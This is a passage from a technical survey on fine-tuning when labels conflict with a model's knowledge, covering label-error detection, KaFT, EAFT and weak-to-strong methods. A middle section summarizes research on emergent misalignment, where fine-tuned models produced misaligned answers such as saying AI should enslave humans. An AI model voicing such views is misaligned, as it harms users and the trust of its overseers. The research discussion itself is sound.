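The last column follows from the other two, because the experts checked only disagreements. The label was wrong in about 46% of disagreements, and in more than two-thirds of those where the models' confidence was above 95%. In one such example, the source text described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016, but the dataset labelled the statement "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with it. The models gave the correct label a probability of 98%.

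These results may be too optimistic for knowledge conflicts. The models could read the source text, whereas a model that contradicts a factual label relies on what it learned in pretraining. The experts were also two of the paper's authors. On the other hand, the true label error rates could be higher than the table shows, since nobody checked the labels that matched the models' answers.

Well-known tests of factual knowledge also contain many errors. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues had experts re-examine MMLU questions and estimated that 6.5% of the benchmark contains an error, such as a wrong answer key, more than one right answer or unclear wording. Of the virology questions they examined, 57% had errors. Such errors make models look more overconfident than they are, because a right answer counts as a mistake when the key is wrong. They could account for a few points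 of the calibration errors measured on MMLU.

An older method adjusts for a model being more confident about some categories than others. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set a separate threshold for each class $j$, equal to the average probability that the model gives to $j$ on examples labelled $j$:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_{\tilde{y}=j}|}\sum_{x \in X_{\tilde{y}=j}} \hat{p}(\tilde{y}=j;\, x)$$

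Here $X_{\tilde{y}=j}$ is the set of examples labelled $j$, and $\hat{p}$ is the model's predicted probability. The prediction for each example must come from a model that did not train on it, which usually means splitting the data and training several times. The method assigns an example to class $j$ if the predicted probability of $j$ reaches $t_j$. If several classes reach their thresholds, it chooses the most probable one. If the assigned class differs from the example's label, the label is a suspected error.

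Suppose a news classifier gives articles labelled "sport" an average probability of 95% for sport, and articles labelled "politics" an average of only 60% for politics. The method would flag an article labelled "sport" if the model gives it 65% for politics, because that is above the politics average. It would not flag an article labelled "politics" if the model gives it 90% for sport, because that is below the sport average. A single threshold of 80% would flag only the second article.

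Counting the suspected errors for each pair of classes also shows which confusions are common. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 images of missiles had the broader label "projectile". Their method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the individual example. It also needs meaningful classes that recur. The letters A to D in a multiple-choice test recur but have no fixed meaning, and many factual questions have an answer that appears only once in the dataset. A developer could instead set a threshold for each subject or type of question, but would have to check that this helps.

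Confident learning can also fail when label errors follow a pattern. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes an audit of 400,000 labels for scanned documents. Errors were frequent because nobody had clearly defined the boundaries between categories. A model trained on those labels learned the same errors and became confident in them, so the auditors had to rely on human review. A base model has an advantage here because it hasn't trained on those labels, unless they were in its pretraining data.

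*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) illustrates how much the accuracy of an automatic estimate of label errors depends on the kind of error. When 20.3% of the labels in a set of small images were randomly wrong, the paper's method estimated 19.4% to 19.5%. On a related set where human annotators had mislabeled 41.3% of the images, it estimated only about 19%. For a text classifier on news articles with 37.4% wrong labels, it estimated about 1%. A low estimate from an automatic method is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is clean.

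### Settling individual cases

Sometimes the model and the label disagree but neither is wrong. If a question has several valid answers, the developer can keep the label and remove the flag. In tasks such as recognizing emotions, careful readers can also interpret the same sentence differently. In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) try to separate errors from reasonable differences by putting an example and its label into the prompt, then asking the model to label the example again. The model could simply copy the label, so a different answer suggests that the label fits the text poorly.

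For facts that change, the next thing to check is the date. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested four pretrained models on 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as a new head of government or company chief executive. All four gave the earlier holder a higher probability than the later one in 53% to 54% of the records. In cases where a model had demonstrably learned the newer name but gave the older one a higher probability by default, adding a date to the question recovered the newer name 61% to 81% of the time.

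A developer can apply the same test to a flagged example. If the model answers "Donald Trump" to a question about the current president, but "Joe Biden" when the question specifies 2023, it has already learned the fact in the label, and the two answers differ because they apply to different years. The label may still be unsuitable if users will ask about the present. Hossain and colleagues tried to detect these cases automatically from the model's internal activity, but their detector did little better than chance, so developers need to check questions whose answers change over time separately.

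If the date doesn't explain the disagreement, the developer can check an outside source, preferably one that probably wasn't the basis for either the dataset or the model's answer. An official register is better evidence of who ran a company in 2023 than an encyclopedia article that both may be based on. The source may support the label, the model's answer, both or neither. If it supports neither, the developer has a reason to set the example aside.

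A language model can do much of this comparison, with some errors. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5 mini as a judge on 1,853 answers that humans had already marked. The model accepted 4 of 873 incorrect answers and rejected 83 of 980 correct ones (8.5%), typically because they were hedged or incomplete. The researchers had first excluded answers on which the judge changed its verdict from wrong to right, so these error rates are probably too low.

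If a judge did as well on the 641 flagged labels, it would reject about 174 of the 175 wrong labels and about 40 of the 466 right ones. About 81% of the rejected labels would be wrong, compared with 27% of all the flagged labels. A person would then review about 214 labels instead of 641.

Another option is to check the model's answer with a second model. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, ran one model's answer through another and measured how improbable the second model rated each token, or how uncertain its predictions were. This detected errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did on tests of general knowledge, trivia and mathematics. The advantage is greatest for confident errors, which by definition the first model's uncertainty can't reveal.

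A second model's probabilities can also be used to measure support for the label. In *SupportCal*, Luo and colleagues divide the probability that a reference model gives an answer by the probability it gives its top answer. They use this ratio to adjust confidence, but it would also suit flagged labels. If the second model gives its top answer 45% and the label 40%, the ratio is 0.89 and the label remains plausible. If it gives them 90% and 4%, the ratio is 0.04 and the label has little support.

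A second model's agreement with the first is stronger evidence against a label when the two models tend to make different mistakes. Suppose the second model is also 92% accurate and its errors are independent of the first model's. It would give the first model's answer rather than the label on about 165 of the 641 flagged questions, and the label would be wrong in 92% of those cases. If it instead repeated half of the first model's errors, it would give the first model's answer on about 390 questions, and the label would be wrong in only 40% of them.

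Models from different developers still train on much of the same web text, so there is a real risk that two models agree because both learned the same error, especially for popular myths. Their agreement is better evidence that the answer is correct if they differ in training data or if one of them has access to a reliable source.

Expert review is still necessary where sources conflict or the question requires judgment. Reviewers should see the examples in random order, without knowing which answer came from the dataset, and discuss their disagreements afterwards, as the experts in Nahum and colleagues' study did. At three minutes per case, one person would need 32 hours to review the 641 flagged questions, compared with 300 hours for the whole dataset. A developer who can't do this much review could check only the cases where an error would do the most harm, such as drug doses, and leave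 the other unresolved examples out of training.

### The cost of siding with a wrong label

If the developer keeps a wrong label, fine-tuning replaces the model's correct answer with a false one. The damage can also spread to linked facts, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

Fine-tuning on enough bad answers can also cause emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant added security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

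Turner, Soligo and colleagues found the same effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) when they fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to general questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also found it with wrong mathematics answers, which are closer to ordinary wrong labels.

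Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think the model learns to imitate the kind of person who would give such answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI identified a pattern of internal activity that they associate with morally questionable characters. This pattern became stronger after training on incorrect advice, and suppressing it reduced the misalignment. Further training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behavior.

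A control experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this view. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same flawed code but did not become misaligned. The assistant's apparent intention seems to matter, not just the content of its answers.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' rival explanation is a mismatch between the model's answers and the beliefs that survive fine-tuning. This applies more directly to knowledge conflicts, but it doesn't obviously account for the insecure code, which is not a false statement. The two explanations may be compatible. If a model still holds its old belief, a label that contradicts it may look like the answer of a dishonest or careless person, and the model may learn to imitate that person.

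The datasets in these experiments consisted almost entirely of bad answers, so the results don't imply that 3% of scattered label errors would make a model misaligned. The risk is probably greater when errors are concentrated, such as when one contractor writes a whole batch of wrong medical answers. Selecting examples can also concentrate errors. In the invented dataset, a developer who tried to correct the model's beliefs by fine-tuning only on the flagged conflicts would raise the share of wrong labels from 3% to 27%.

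## Dropping, rewriting or down-weighting conflicting examples

A developer who has flagged a conflict can drop the example, rewrite its label, or give it less weight in training. Dropping the example favors the model's existing answer, because it leaves that answer unchanged. Replacing the label with the model's answer favors that answer more strongly, because training then reinforces it. Giving the example less weight still favors the label, but only weakly.

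### Training on the most conflicting examples alone

Zhong and colleagues split the 10,178 MedQA training questions into quarters by KaFT's score, the share of 100 sampled answers that match the label. They fine-tuned four models on each quarter separately and averaged their accuracy over six medical tests, three in English and three in Chinese.

| Training data | Mistral-7B | Qwen1.5-7B | LLaMA3-8B | LLaMA3-3B |
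| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 43.3% | 63.9% | 54.2% | 45.3% |
| Quarter with least conflict | 46.3% | 63.9% | 54.8% | 47.0% |
| Second quarter | 47.4% | 64.7% | 55.4% | 46.1% |
| Third quarter | 45.9% | 56.8% | 54.2% | 42.0% |
| Quarter with most conflict | 24.4% | 20.6% | 27.2% | 21.8% |

Training on the most conflicting quarter of the examples ruined all four models. The least conflicting quarter worked best for only one, presumably because the models could already produce most of its answers and so gained little from it.

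To see what LLaMA3-8B had lost, the researchers also divided the MedQA test questions into quarters by conflict:

| Test questions | After training on most conflict | After training on least conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most conflict | 28.9% | 7.6% |
| Third quarter | 28.0% | 47.2% |
| Second quarter | 25.8% | 88.4% |
| Least conflict | 25.1% | 98.8% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the model learned the conflicting material at the expense of its earlier abilities, but random guessing would also score about 25% on every row. Each quarter has about 318 questions, so the standard error is 2.4 points and 28.9% is not clearly better than guessing. Guessing would also raise the score on the most conflicting questions, since the model usually got those wrong before.

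The flat results suggest that the model stopped using its knowledge to answer, rather than losing individual facts. If it had lost facts one by one, it should have scored higher on the questions where its knowledge had been strongest. It also still scored 38.0% on the medical parts of MMLU, well above chance.

Qwen1.5-7B gives stronger evidence because it fell below chance, scoring 15.6% on MedQA and 14.7% on medical MMLU. To score that low, a model has to identify the right answer often enough to avoid it. As with the incompatible training sets described earlier, the model may have learned to avoid its original first choice. Before training, it answered 48.9% of MedQA correctly. If it now always rejected that first choice and guessed among the other three options, it would score about 17%. The same calculation gives 12% for medical MMLU. Both are close to the actual scores, though the other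 four tests don't fit this pattern.

The result is a good reason not to fine-tune on conflicting examples alone. It is weaker evidence about ordinary datasets, where conflicts are mixed with other examples. Training on all of MedQA, including the same harmful quarter, improved all four models.

### Dropping, relabelling and down-weighting compared

KaFT keeps every example but multiplies its loss by a weight $R_i$:

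$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i R_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The weight is 0.1 for the most conflicting quarter, 0.5 for the next, and 1 for the other two. Zhong and colleagues compared this with ordinary SFT, with dropping the most conflicting quarter, and with relabelling that quarter with the model's own answers:

| Model | Ordinary SFT | Dropping | Relabelling | KaFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 46.61% | 48.22% | 47.34% | 49.01% |
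| Qwen1.5-7B | 64.19% | 64.50% | 64.67% | 65.25% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 54.62% | 55.33% | 55.55% | 55.96% |
| LLaMA3-3B | 47.22% | 46.98% | 46.88% | 48.30% |

KaFT beat ordinary SFT by 2.4 points for Mistral-7B and by 1.1 to 1.3 points for the other three models. Sampling error on these averages is roughly half a point, so KaFT's 0.4-point lead over relabelling for LLaMA3-8B could be due to chance. Its advantage over ordinary SFT is more credible because it appears in all four models.

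The large gain for Mistral-7B may partly reflect one bad run of ordinary SFT, which scored 43.8% on MedMCQA, one of the six tests, and did worse there than the base model. The researchers tried eight other combinations of weights for Mistral-7B, and all beat equal weights. Two of these left the most conflicting quarter at full weight and reduced only the next quarter. The researchers tried the combinations on the same six tests they used for the main comparison, which tends to overstate the best combination's gain. Assigning the same weights to random quarters would have been a useful control.

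The evidence for keeping some conflicting examples is also modest. When the researchers returned a random 25% of the most conflicting quarter to the training data, Mistral-7B's average rose from 48.2% to 48.8%, and LLaMA3-3B's from 47.0% to 47.2%. Returning the whole quarter lowered Mistral-7B's average to 46.6%, while the amount returned made almost no difference for LLaMA3-3B. (The two models' names are swapped in the paper's detailed results.)

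Dropping and relabelling did worse outside medicine. Zhong and colleagues trained LLaMA3-8B separately on history, engineering and law questions, and tested each version on all three subjects:

| Training subject | Ordinary SFT | Dropping | Relabelling | KaFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History | 65.9% | 64.0% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| Engineering | 59.9% | 59.3% | 57.2% | 60.9% |
| Law | 63.2% | 61.9% | 60.0% | 64.3% |

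The base model scored 53.5%, so it gained far more from these labels than LLaMA3-8B had gained from MedQA. This may explain why relabelling was the worst choice, because it replaced labels the model could learn from with the model's own mistakes. KaFT's lead over ordinary SFT is about one point on 750 test questions, which could be due to chance.

Some evidence suggests that KaFT also preserves ability outside the training domain. Mistral-7B averaged 47.1% on history, engineering and law before medical training, 51.7% after ordinary SFT and 54.0% after KaFT. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot made-up content in other texts, KaFT beat ordinary SFT by about two points for both models tested, though recognizing false content is a different skill from not producing it. All of these experiments used multiple-choice training questions and models with at most eight billion parameters.

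### Supplying the knowledge or teaching refusal

Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Verification to Nip Hallucination in the Bud*, extended this kind of treatment to free-text instructions. Their method, Knowledge Consistent Alignment, gives the base model a short exam before fine-tuning:

1. GPT-3.5 decides whether an instruction requires outside knowledge.
2. If so, it writes a passage containing that knowledge and three multiple-choice questions about it.
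3. The base model answers the questions. If its score is below 0.67, the example counts as inconsistent with the model's knowledge.

Two right answers out of three give a score of 0.667, so the model has to get all three right to pass. This is strict, since a model with a 90% chance of getting each question right would fail 27% of the time. The exam also doesn't measure how confident the model is in its wrong answers, so the flagged examples include both conflicts with the model's knowledge and gaps in it.

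Wan and colleagues tried three treatments for the flagged examples. They added the passage to the prompt, dropped the example, or replaced the response with a statement that the model doesn't know the necessary facts. They trained four models on 70,000 instructions, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer contained false claims and how helpful it was on a scale of 1 to 10. These are the results for Llama-2 13B on two of the four tests:

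| Treatment | False claims, WizardLMEval | Helpfulness | False claims, TruthfulQA | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary SFT | 38.1% | 7.99 | 50.5% | 7.68 |
| Adding the passage | 36.1% | 7.93 | 46.8% | 7.85 |
| Dropping | 36.6% | 7.97 | 50.0% | 7.71 |
| Teaching refusal | 37.6% | 5.68 | 40.4% | 6.27 |

Dropping the conflicting examples reduced the rate of false claims for every model on every test, usually by one to four points. Adding the passage did the same for three of the models, but it made Pythia 7B worse on three of the four tests. About 30% of Pythia's training examples were flagged, and Wan and colleagues suggest that the model came to depend on the added passages, which the test prompts did not include.

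The rates for refusal need adjusting because they leave out the questions that the model declined to answer. Llama-2 13B declined 30.2% of the WizardLMEval prompts. Counting all prompts, false answers fell from 38% to 26%, but answers without false claims fell further, from 62% to 44%. The trade-off was better on TruthfulQA, where false answers fell from 51% to 31% and answers without false claims fell only from 49% to 46%. Pythia was the most extreme case. It declined about 95% of the TruthfulQA questions, so its reported rate of 60% is based on about five answers.

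Adding the passage avoids the choice between the model's answer and the label during training, since the model can copy the fact instead of recalling it. For the same reason, it probably does little to correct a false belief. The passage also comes from GPT-3.5 and may be wrong. Training a model to refuse works better when it lacks knowledge than when its knowledge conflicts with the label. The model can learn to decline when it is unsure, but its probabilities don't separate confident mistakes from confident right answers.

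### Rewriting answers with the model's knowledge

*NILE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rewrites the training answers to fit the model's knowledge. It uses a few examples to prompt the base model to write out its knowledge about an instruction, then prompts GPT-4 to revise the original answer to agree with that knowledge. A filter restores the original answer where the revision seems to fit the model poorly.

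The filter uses what Hu and colleagues call the internal consistency index:

$$\text{ICI} = \frac{\ell(a \mid q, k)}{\ell(a \mid q)}$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log probability of the revised answer's tokens, $q$ is the instruction and $k$ is the model's stated knowledge. A high index is meant to show that the knowledge makes the answer more probable. As written, though, the formula gives a lower index in that case, because log probabilities are negative. For example, the index is 0.5 if the knowledge raises the average from −2 to −1, and 1.5 if the knowledge lowers it to −3. The software may use a different sign. The filter has little effect in any case, since it restores only 1% to 2% of the original answers, and stricter settings generally didn't help.

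Hu and colleagues report gains of up to 66.6% on Arena-Hard, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of a reference model. The largest gain was LLaMA-3.1-8B's, from 3.6 to 6.0 points. In a control where GPT-4 rewrote the answers without seeing the model's knowledge, the score reached 4.2, so most of the gain seems to come from using that knowledge. Mistral-7B's score on a similar test, AlpacaEval 2, rose from 12.8 to 21.6, but the control reached 18.2, so rewriting by GPT-4 alone accounts for about 60% of that gain.

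The source of the knowledge also matters. Revising LLaMA-3.1-8B's training data with Mistral's knowledge instead of LLaMA's own lowered the model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 64.0% to 22.3%. Its Arena-Hard score barely changed (5.2 to 5.1), so the drop may reflect a problem with answer format more than a loss of reasoning ability. With another training dataset, the BIG-Bench Hard score fell by only three points.

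None of these benchmarks measures whether the rewritten answers are true. If the model has learned a falsehood, NILE prompts GPT-4 to write an answer consistent with it. GPT-4 may correct the mistake anyway, but NILE doesn't check whether it does. Rewriting is safest when the model's answer and the label match on the facts and differ only in wording or detail.

### Letting the model overrule its labels

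Sometimes the labels come from a source less capable than the model. Burns and colleagues studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for humans supervising models more capable than themselves. They trained a small GPT-4-family model on true labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They wanted the larger model to learn the task without copying the smaller one's mistakes.

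Their auxiliary confidence loss rewards the larger model for trusting its own predictions. For a yes-or-no question, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat{f}(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the larger model's probability of "yes", $f_w(x)$ is the weaker model's, $\hat{f}(x)$ is $f(x)$ rounded to 0 or 1, and CE is the cross-entropy. The rounding threshold varies so that half of each batch counts as "yes", which prevents the model from giving the same answer to everything. The weight $\alpha$ rises from zero to 0.5 during the first fifth of training, or to 0.75 for the largest models.

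The loss is equivalent to training toward the mixture $(1-\alpha) f_w + \alpha \hat{f}$, where $f_w$ is the weak label and $\hat{f}$ is the larger model's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the weak label puts the probability of "yes" at 90% and the larger model puts it at 5%, which rounds to 0. Ordinary training pulls the larger model toward 90%. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the target is 45%, and with $\alpha = 0.75$ it is 22.5%. Both are below 50%, so the model can keep answering "no". Self-distillation also mixes the label with a model's prediction, but it uses the unrounded prediction of a frozen earlier copy.

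Burns and colleagues measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered. If the weak supervisor scores 60%, a large model trained on true labels scores 90%, and one trained on weak labels scores 75%, the model trained on weak labels has recovered half the gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the new loss raised the median recovery over 22 language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the student was small, the new loss did slightly worse than ordinary training.

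How well the method works depends on the kind of errors in the labels. Random errors do little harm, because the student can't predict them and learns the underlying pattern instead. Predictable errors do much more harm. When the researchers added the supervisor's opinion to every prompt, so that the student could copy it, average recovery fell to 0.2% with ordinary training and 4.6% with the confidence loss. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied labels that rely on a misleading pattern in the data. Where weak-to-strong training failed, retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved the results.

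Later tests of the confidence loss found smaller and less reliable gains. In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025), it helped GPT-2 models only slightly, though with a low $\alpha$ of 0.2. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested it with GPT-2 as the supervisor and Qwen-14B as the student:

| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
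| Weak supervisor | 64.7% | 64.9% | 67.2% |
| Ordinary training on its labels | 77.9% | 65.9% | 72.0% |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | 82.2% | 62.2% | 73.4% |
| Selective method | 83.3% | 68.6% | 75.1% |
| Training on true labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

On BoolQ, the student trained with the confidence loss scored below its supervisor. With a better supervisor, the loss helped on SciQ and BoolQ and made no difference on CosmosQA. Lang and colleagues' selective method trains a classifier on other data with true labels to predict whether the student knows the answer to a question. If the predicted chance is above 80%, the method uses the student's answer. Otherwise, it uses the weak label, adjusted toward the labels of similar questions.

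A model's own labels can sometimes replace outside labels completely. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning Llama 3 models on labels the models generated themselves, chosen to be coherent with one another. This method matched training on the correct labels for three tasks, including TruthfulQA, and beat training on crowdsourced human labels.

The approach doesn't work everywhere. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic spent a week tuning four earlier methods, including a form of unsupervised elicitation, to predict which chat responses people prefer. The best of these recovered 23% of the gap. A team of Claude agents then developed methods that recovered up to 97%. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, the improvement was only half a point, within the noise.

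That idea estimates how reliable each label is and combines this with the model's own prediction. In simplified form, the probability that answer $c$ is correct, given the label $y$, is

$$P(c \mid y) \propto P(y \mid c)\,P_{\text{model}}(c)$$

Suppose a model gives 92% to one of four options and divides the rest evenly, and the label is one of the other three. If 97% of labels are right, the label has a 73% chance of being correct and the model's answer has a 26% chance. If only 80% of labels are right, the label's chance falls to 25% and the model's answer rises to 71%. Developers can train on these probabilities instead of choosing a single answer if the model is well calibrated and its errors are independent of the labels' errors.

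### Choosing a treatment

In the invented dataset from the previous section, the model disagreed with 175 wrong labels and 466 right ones, and 5 wrong labels went unflagged. Each treatment would leave a different mix:

| Treatment of the 641 disagreements | Wrong labels left in the data | Right labels left that contradict the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep them all | 180 | 466 |
| Drop them all | 5 | 0 |
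| Use the model's answers | 480 | 0 |
| Give them a weight of 0.1 | Equivalent to 22 | Equivalent to 47 |
| Drop only the 214 that a GPT judge rejects | 6 | 426 |

Dropping every example whose label conflicts with the model's answer removes nearly every wrong label, but also every label that could correct the model. Down-weighting these examples reduces the influence of both kinds of label equally, so it suits conflicts that the developer can't resolve. Checking the labels first is much better than either, even if the checker makes some mistakes.

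When the label is wrong and the model is right, the developer should replace the label with the model's answer or drop the example. Replacing the label keeps the question in the training data, but the developer must first confirm that the model's answer is right. In the invented dataset, using the model's answer for all 214 rejected labels would correct about 165 and leave about 49 wrong.

When the model is wrong and the label is right, any treatment that favors the model's answer preserves the error. The developer should keep the label and mix the example with many others that the model already answers correctly. Down-weighting the example may protect other knowledge, but it makes the model less likely to learn the correction. Zhong and colleagues report average accuracy for KaFT, but not how many of the down-weighted answers the model learned.

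If another model wrote the labels, the developer can filter them by how reliable they are. Unlike filtering by disagreement, this can keep a reliable label that contradicts the model being trained. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the labelling model's internal activity whether each of its answers was right. In one test, OLMo2-1B, which answered only 43.1% of the questions correctly, wrote labels for OLMo2-13B. The larger model scored 74.7% after training on a random selection of these labels, 75.1% on the ones the labeller was most confident about, and 80.9% on the ones the network rated most likely to be right. Training on true labels gave 81.2%. The network needs some correctly labelled data from a similar task, and it doesn't work on labels written by people.

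## Weighting the training loss token by token

KaFT lowers the weight of a whole example when the model's answers disagree with its label. In a long response, the disagreement may come down to a single token. A paragraph about the White House might contradict the model only where it names Joe Biden instead of Donald Trump. Several methods therefore give each token $t$ its own weight $w_t$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

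Ordinary SFT sets every weight to 1. The methods in this section calculate the weights from the model's probabilities, so a true label and a false one get the same weight if the model assigns them the same probability.

### Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning

In the pilot experiment described earlier, Diao and colleagues largely prevented the decline in general ability by masking (leaving out of the loss) the label tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy. The pilot didn't compare this with masking equally improbable tokens at high entropy, so it doesn't show that low entropy matters in addition to low probability.

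Their full method, Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT), replaces the mask with a gradual weight:

$$w_t = \frac{H_t^{\text{top-20}}}{\ln 20}$$

The numerator is the entropy over the 20 most probable tokens, and dividing by $\ln 20$, or about 3.0, keeps the weight between 0 and 1. If a rival token has 99% of the probability and the label has 1%, the entropy is 0.056 and the weight is 0.02. If all 20 tokens are equally likely, the weight is 1. In the president example, the weight is 0.08, so the push toward "Joe" has 8% of its usual strength.

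The weight also depends on how many answers are possible. If a model spreads its probability evenly over the four letters of a multiple-choice question, the weight is 0.46. If it splits its probability evenly between two, the weight is 0.23. EAFT therefore also weakens training on some gaps in the model's knowledge, especially in multiple-choice data.

The formula doesn't include the label's probability, so a token that the model predicts correctly at 99% gets the same weight, 0.02, as a conflict in which the model gives 99% to a token other than the label. The low weight on the correctly predicted token has little effect on training, because the ordinary gradient on that token's logit is only 0.01.

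EAFT slows the correction of a conflict but doesn't prevent it, because the entropy and the weight both rise as the label gains probability. In the simple model used earlier, where training moves the logits directly, a label that starts at 1% becomes as likely as the competing token after 28 steps of ordinary training, or about 390 with EAFT. In real training runs, Diao and colleagues tracked the loss on tokens with an entropy of 0.5 nats or less. Ordinary fine-tuning drove this loss toward zero, while EAFT left it roughly stable. They present the stable loss as the method working as intended, but it also means that the model learned few of those labels.

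They trained three models on 19,000 mathematics problems, and versions of the smallest on medical reasoning and on using software tools:

| Model and training domain | Target score: before / SFT / EAFT | General score: before / SFT / EAFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, mathematics | 68.3 / 69.4 / 69.3 | 81.1 / 76.5 / 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, mathematics | 43.8 / 66.5 / 65.5 | 84.8 / 81.6 / 83.7 |
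| GLM4-9B, mathematics | 34.5 / 40.1 / 39.4 | 76.6 / 70.6 / 72.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, medicine | 72.6 / 73.6 / 73.7 | 86.1 / 81.3 / 84.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, tool use | 60.5 / 61.4 / 60.8 | 81.1 / 74.8 / 77.5 |

The 32-billion-parameter model provides the best evidence because it had the most room to improve. EAFT kept 21.7 of the 22.7 points that ordinary fine-tuning added in mathematics, and cut the drop in general performance from 3.2 points to 1.1. Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained only about a point in mathematics with either method.

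The general score averages three tests: MMLU, IFEval (following format instructions) and CLUEWSC (working out what pronouns refer to in Chinese). For Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on mathematics, almost all of EAFT's advantage came from CLUEWSC, where it scored 83.7 against 74.5 for ordinary SFT. The two methods scored almost the same on MMLU (76.6 and 76.5), the test closest to factual knowledge. In the two larger models, ordinary SFT lowered MMLU by 7.2 and 12.9 points, and EAFT lowered it by 5.1 and 9.4. EAFT therefore prevented less than a third of the loss on MMLU, whereas for the 32-billion-parameter model it prevented a much larger share of the loss in the general score.

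Steeper versions of the gate, which square or cube the weight, also preserved general ability better than ordinary SFT. A hard mask that dropped the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy protected general ability too, but Qwen3-4B's mathematics score fell to 65.6, below its score before training. Diao and colleagues infer that confident conflicts carry information needed for the new task. But unlike the pilot's mask, this one dropped low-entropy tokens whatever their probability, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the conflicts.

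In the invented dataset from earlier sections, EAFT would weaken training on all 641 disagreements. The label is right in 466 of them, so EAFT would mostly be protecting the model's confident errors.

### Five other ways to set the weight

In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proposed Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which weights each token's loss by the label's current probability $p$. Their argument draws on reinforcement learning, in which a model samples answers and training reinforces those that get a reward. The gradient of ordinary SFT equals that of reinforcement learning in which only the label gets a reward, and the reward is $1/p$. A label with a probability of 1% therefore gets 100 times the reward of one with a probability of 100%. Multiplying the loss by $p$ makes the reward 1 for every label.

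The argument overstates SFT's instability. A model that gives the label a probability of 1% would sample it only 1% of the time, which cancels the large reward and leaves the bounded gradient calculated earlier. DFT's weight still changes training substantially. The push on the label's logit becomes $p(1-p)$, which is greatest at 50% and about 0.01 at both 1% and 99%, so a label that flatly contradicts the model's knowledge gets no more push than one it has already learned.

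*ProFit* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains only on tokens above a probability threshold $\tau$. The method is based on a test in which Gemini 3 Pro sorted the tokens of reference answers into those that carry the reasoning and those that another wording could replace. Under Qwen3-4B-Base, the essential tokens mostly had high probabilities, while most low-probability tokens were replaceable. In a factual answer, the threshold may exclude the fact itself, and Liu and colleagues say that their assumption that improbable tokens are replaceable holds mainly for reasoning and mathematics.

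*Probability-Entropy Calibration* describes RankTuner, a method that can instead raise the weight of tokens the model gets confidently wrong. It compares the label's rank among the model's predictions with the rank expected given the model's uncertainty. A label ranked tenth is unremarkable if the model spreads probability over many tokens, but suggests a serious error if the model gave nearly all of it to another token. The paper criticizes entropy weighting for favoring filler words such as "umm", which almost anything could follow. In a test with noise inserted into the training text, the top tenth of tokens by weight contained 55% of the noise under entropy weighting, 40% under probability weighting and 26% under RankTuner.

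RankTuner estimates the expected rank with a quantity $s$ calculated from the entropy, and replaces the label's actual rank with $1/p$, the largest value that rank could have. The weight is $(p\,s)^{-K}$, where the exponent $K$ shrinks as the ranks grow. In a conflict with a single rival, the label ranks second but $1/p$ is 100, so the weight is 6.2 instead of the 1.3 that the actual ranks would give. For mathematics, however, the researchers multiply this weight by $p$, which turns the increase into a steep reduction.

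Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, asked which weights bring a model closest to the experts who wrote the training answers, for a limited amount of change to the model. Their ideal coefficient is

$$\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

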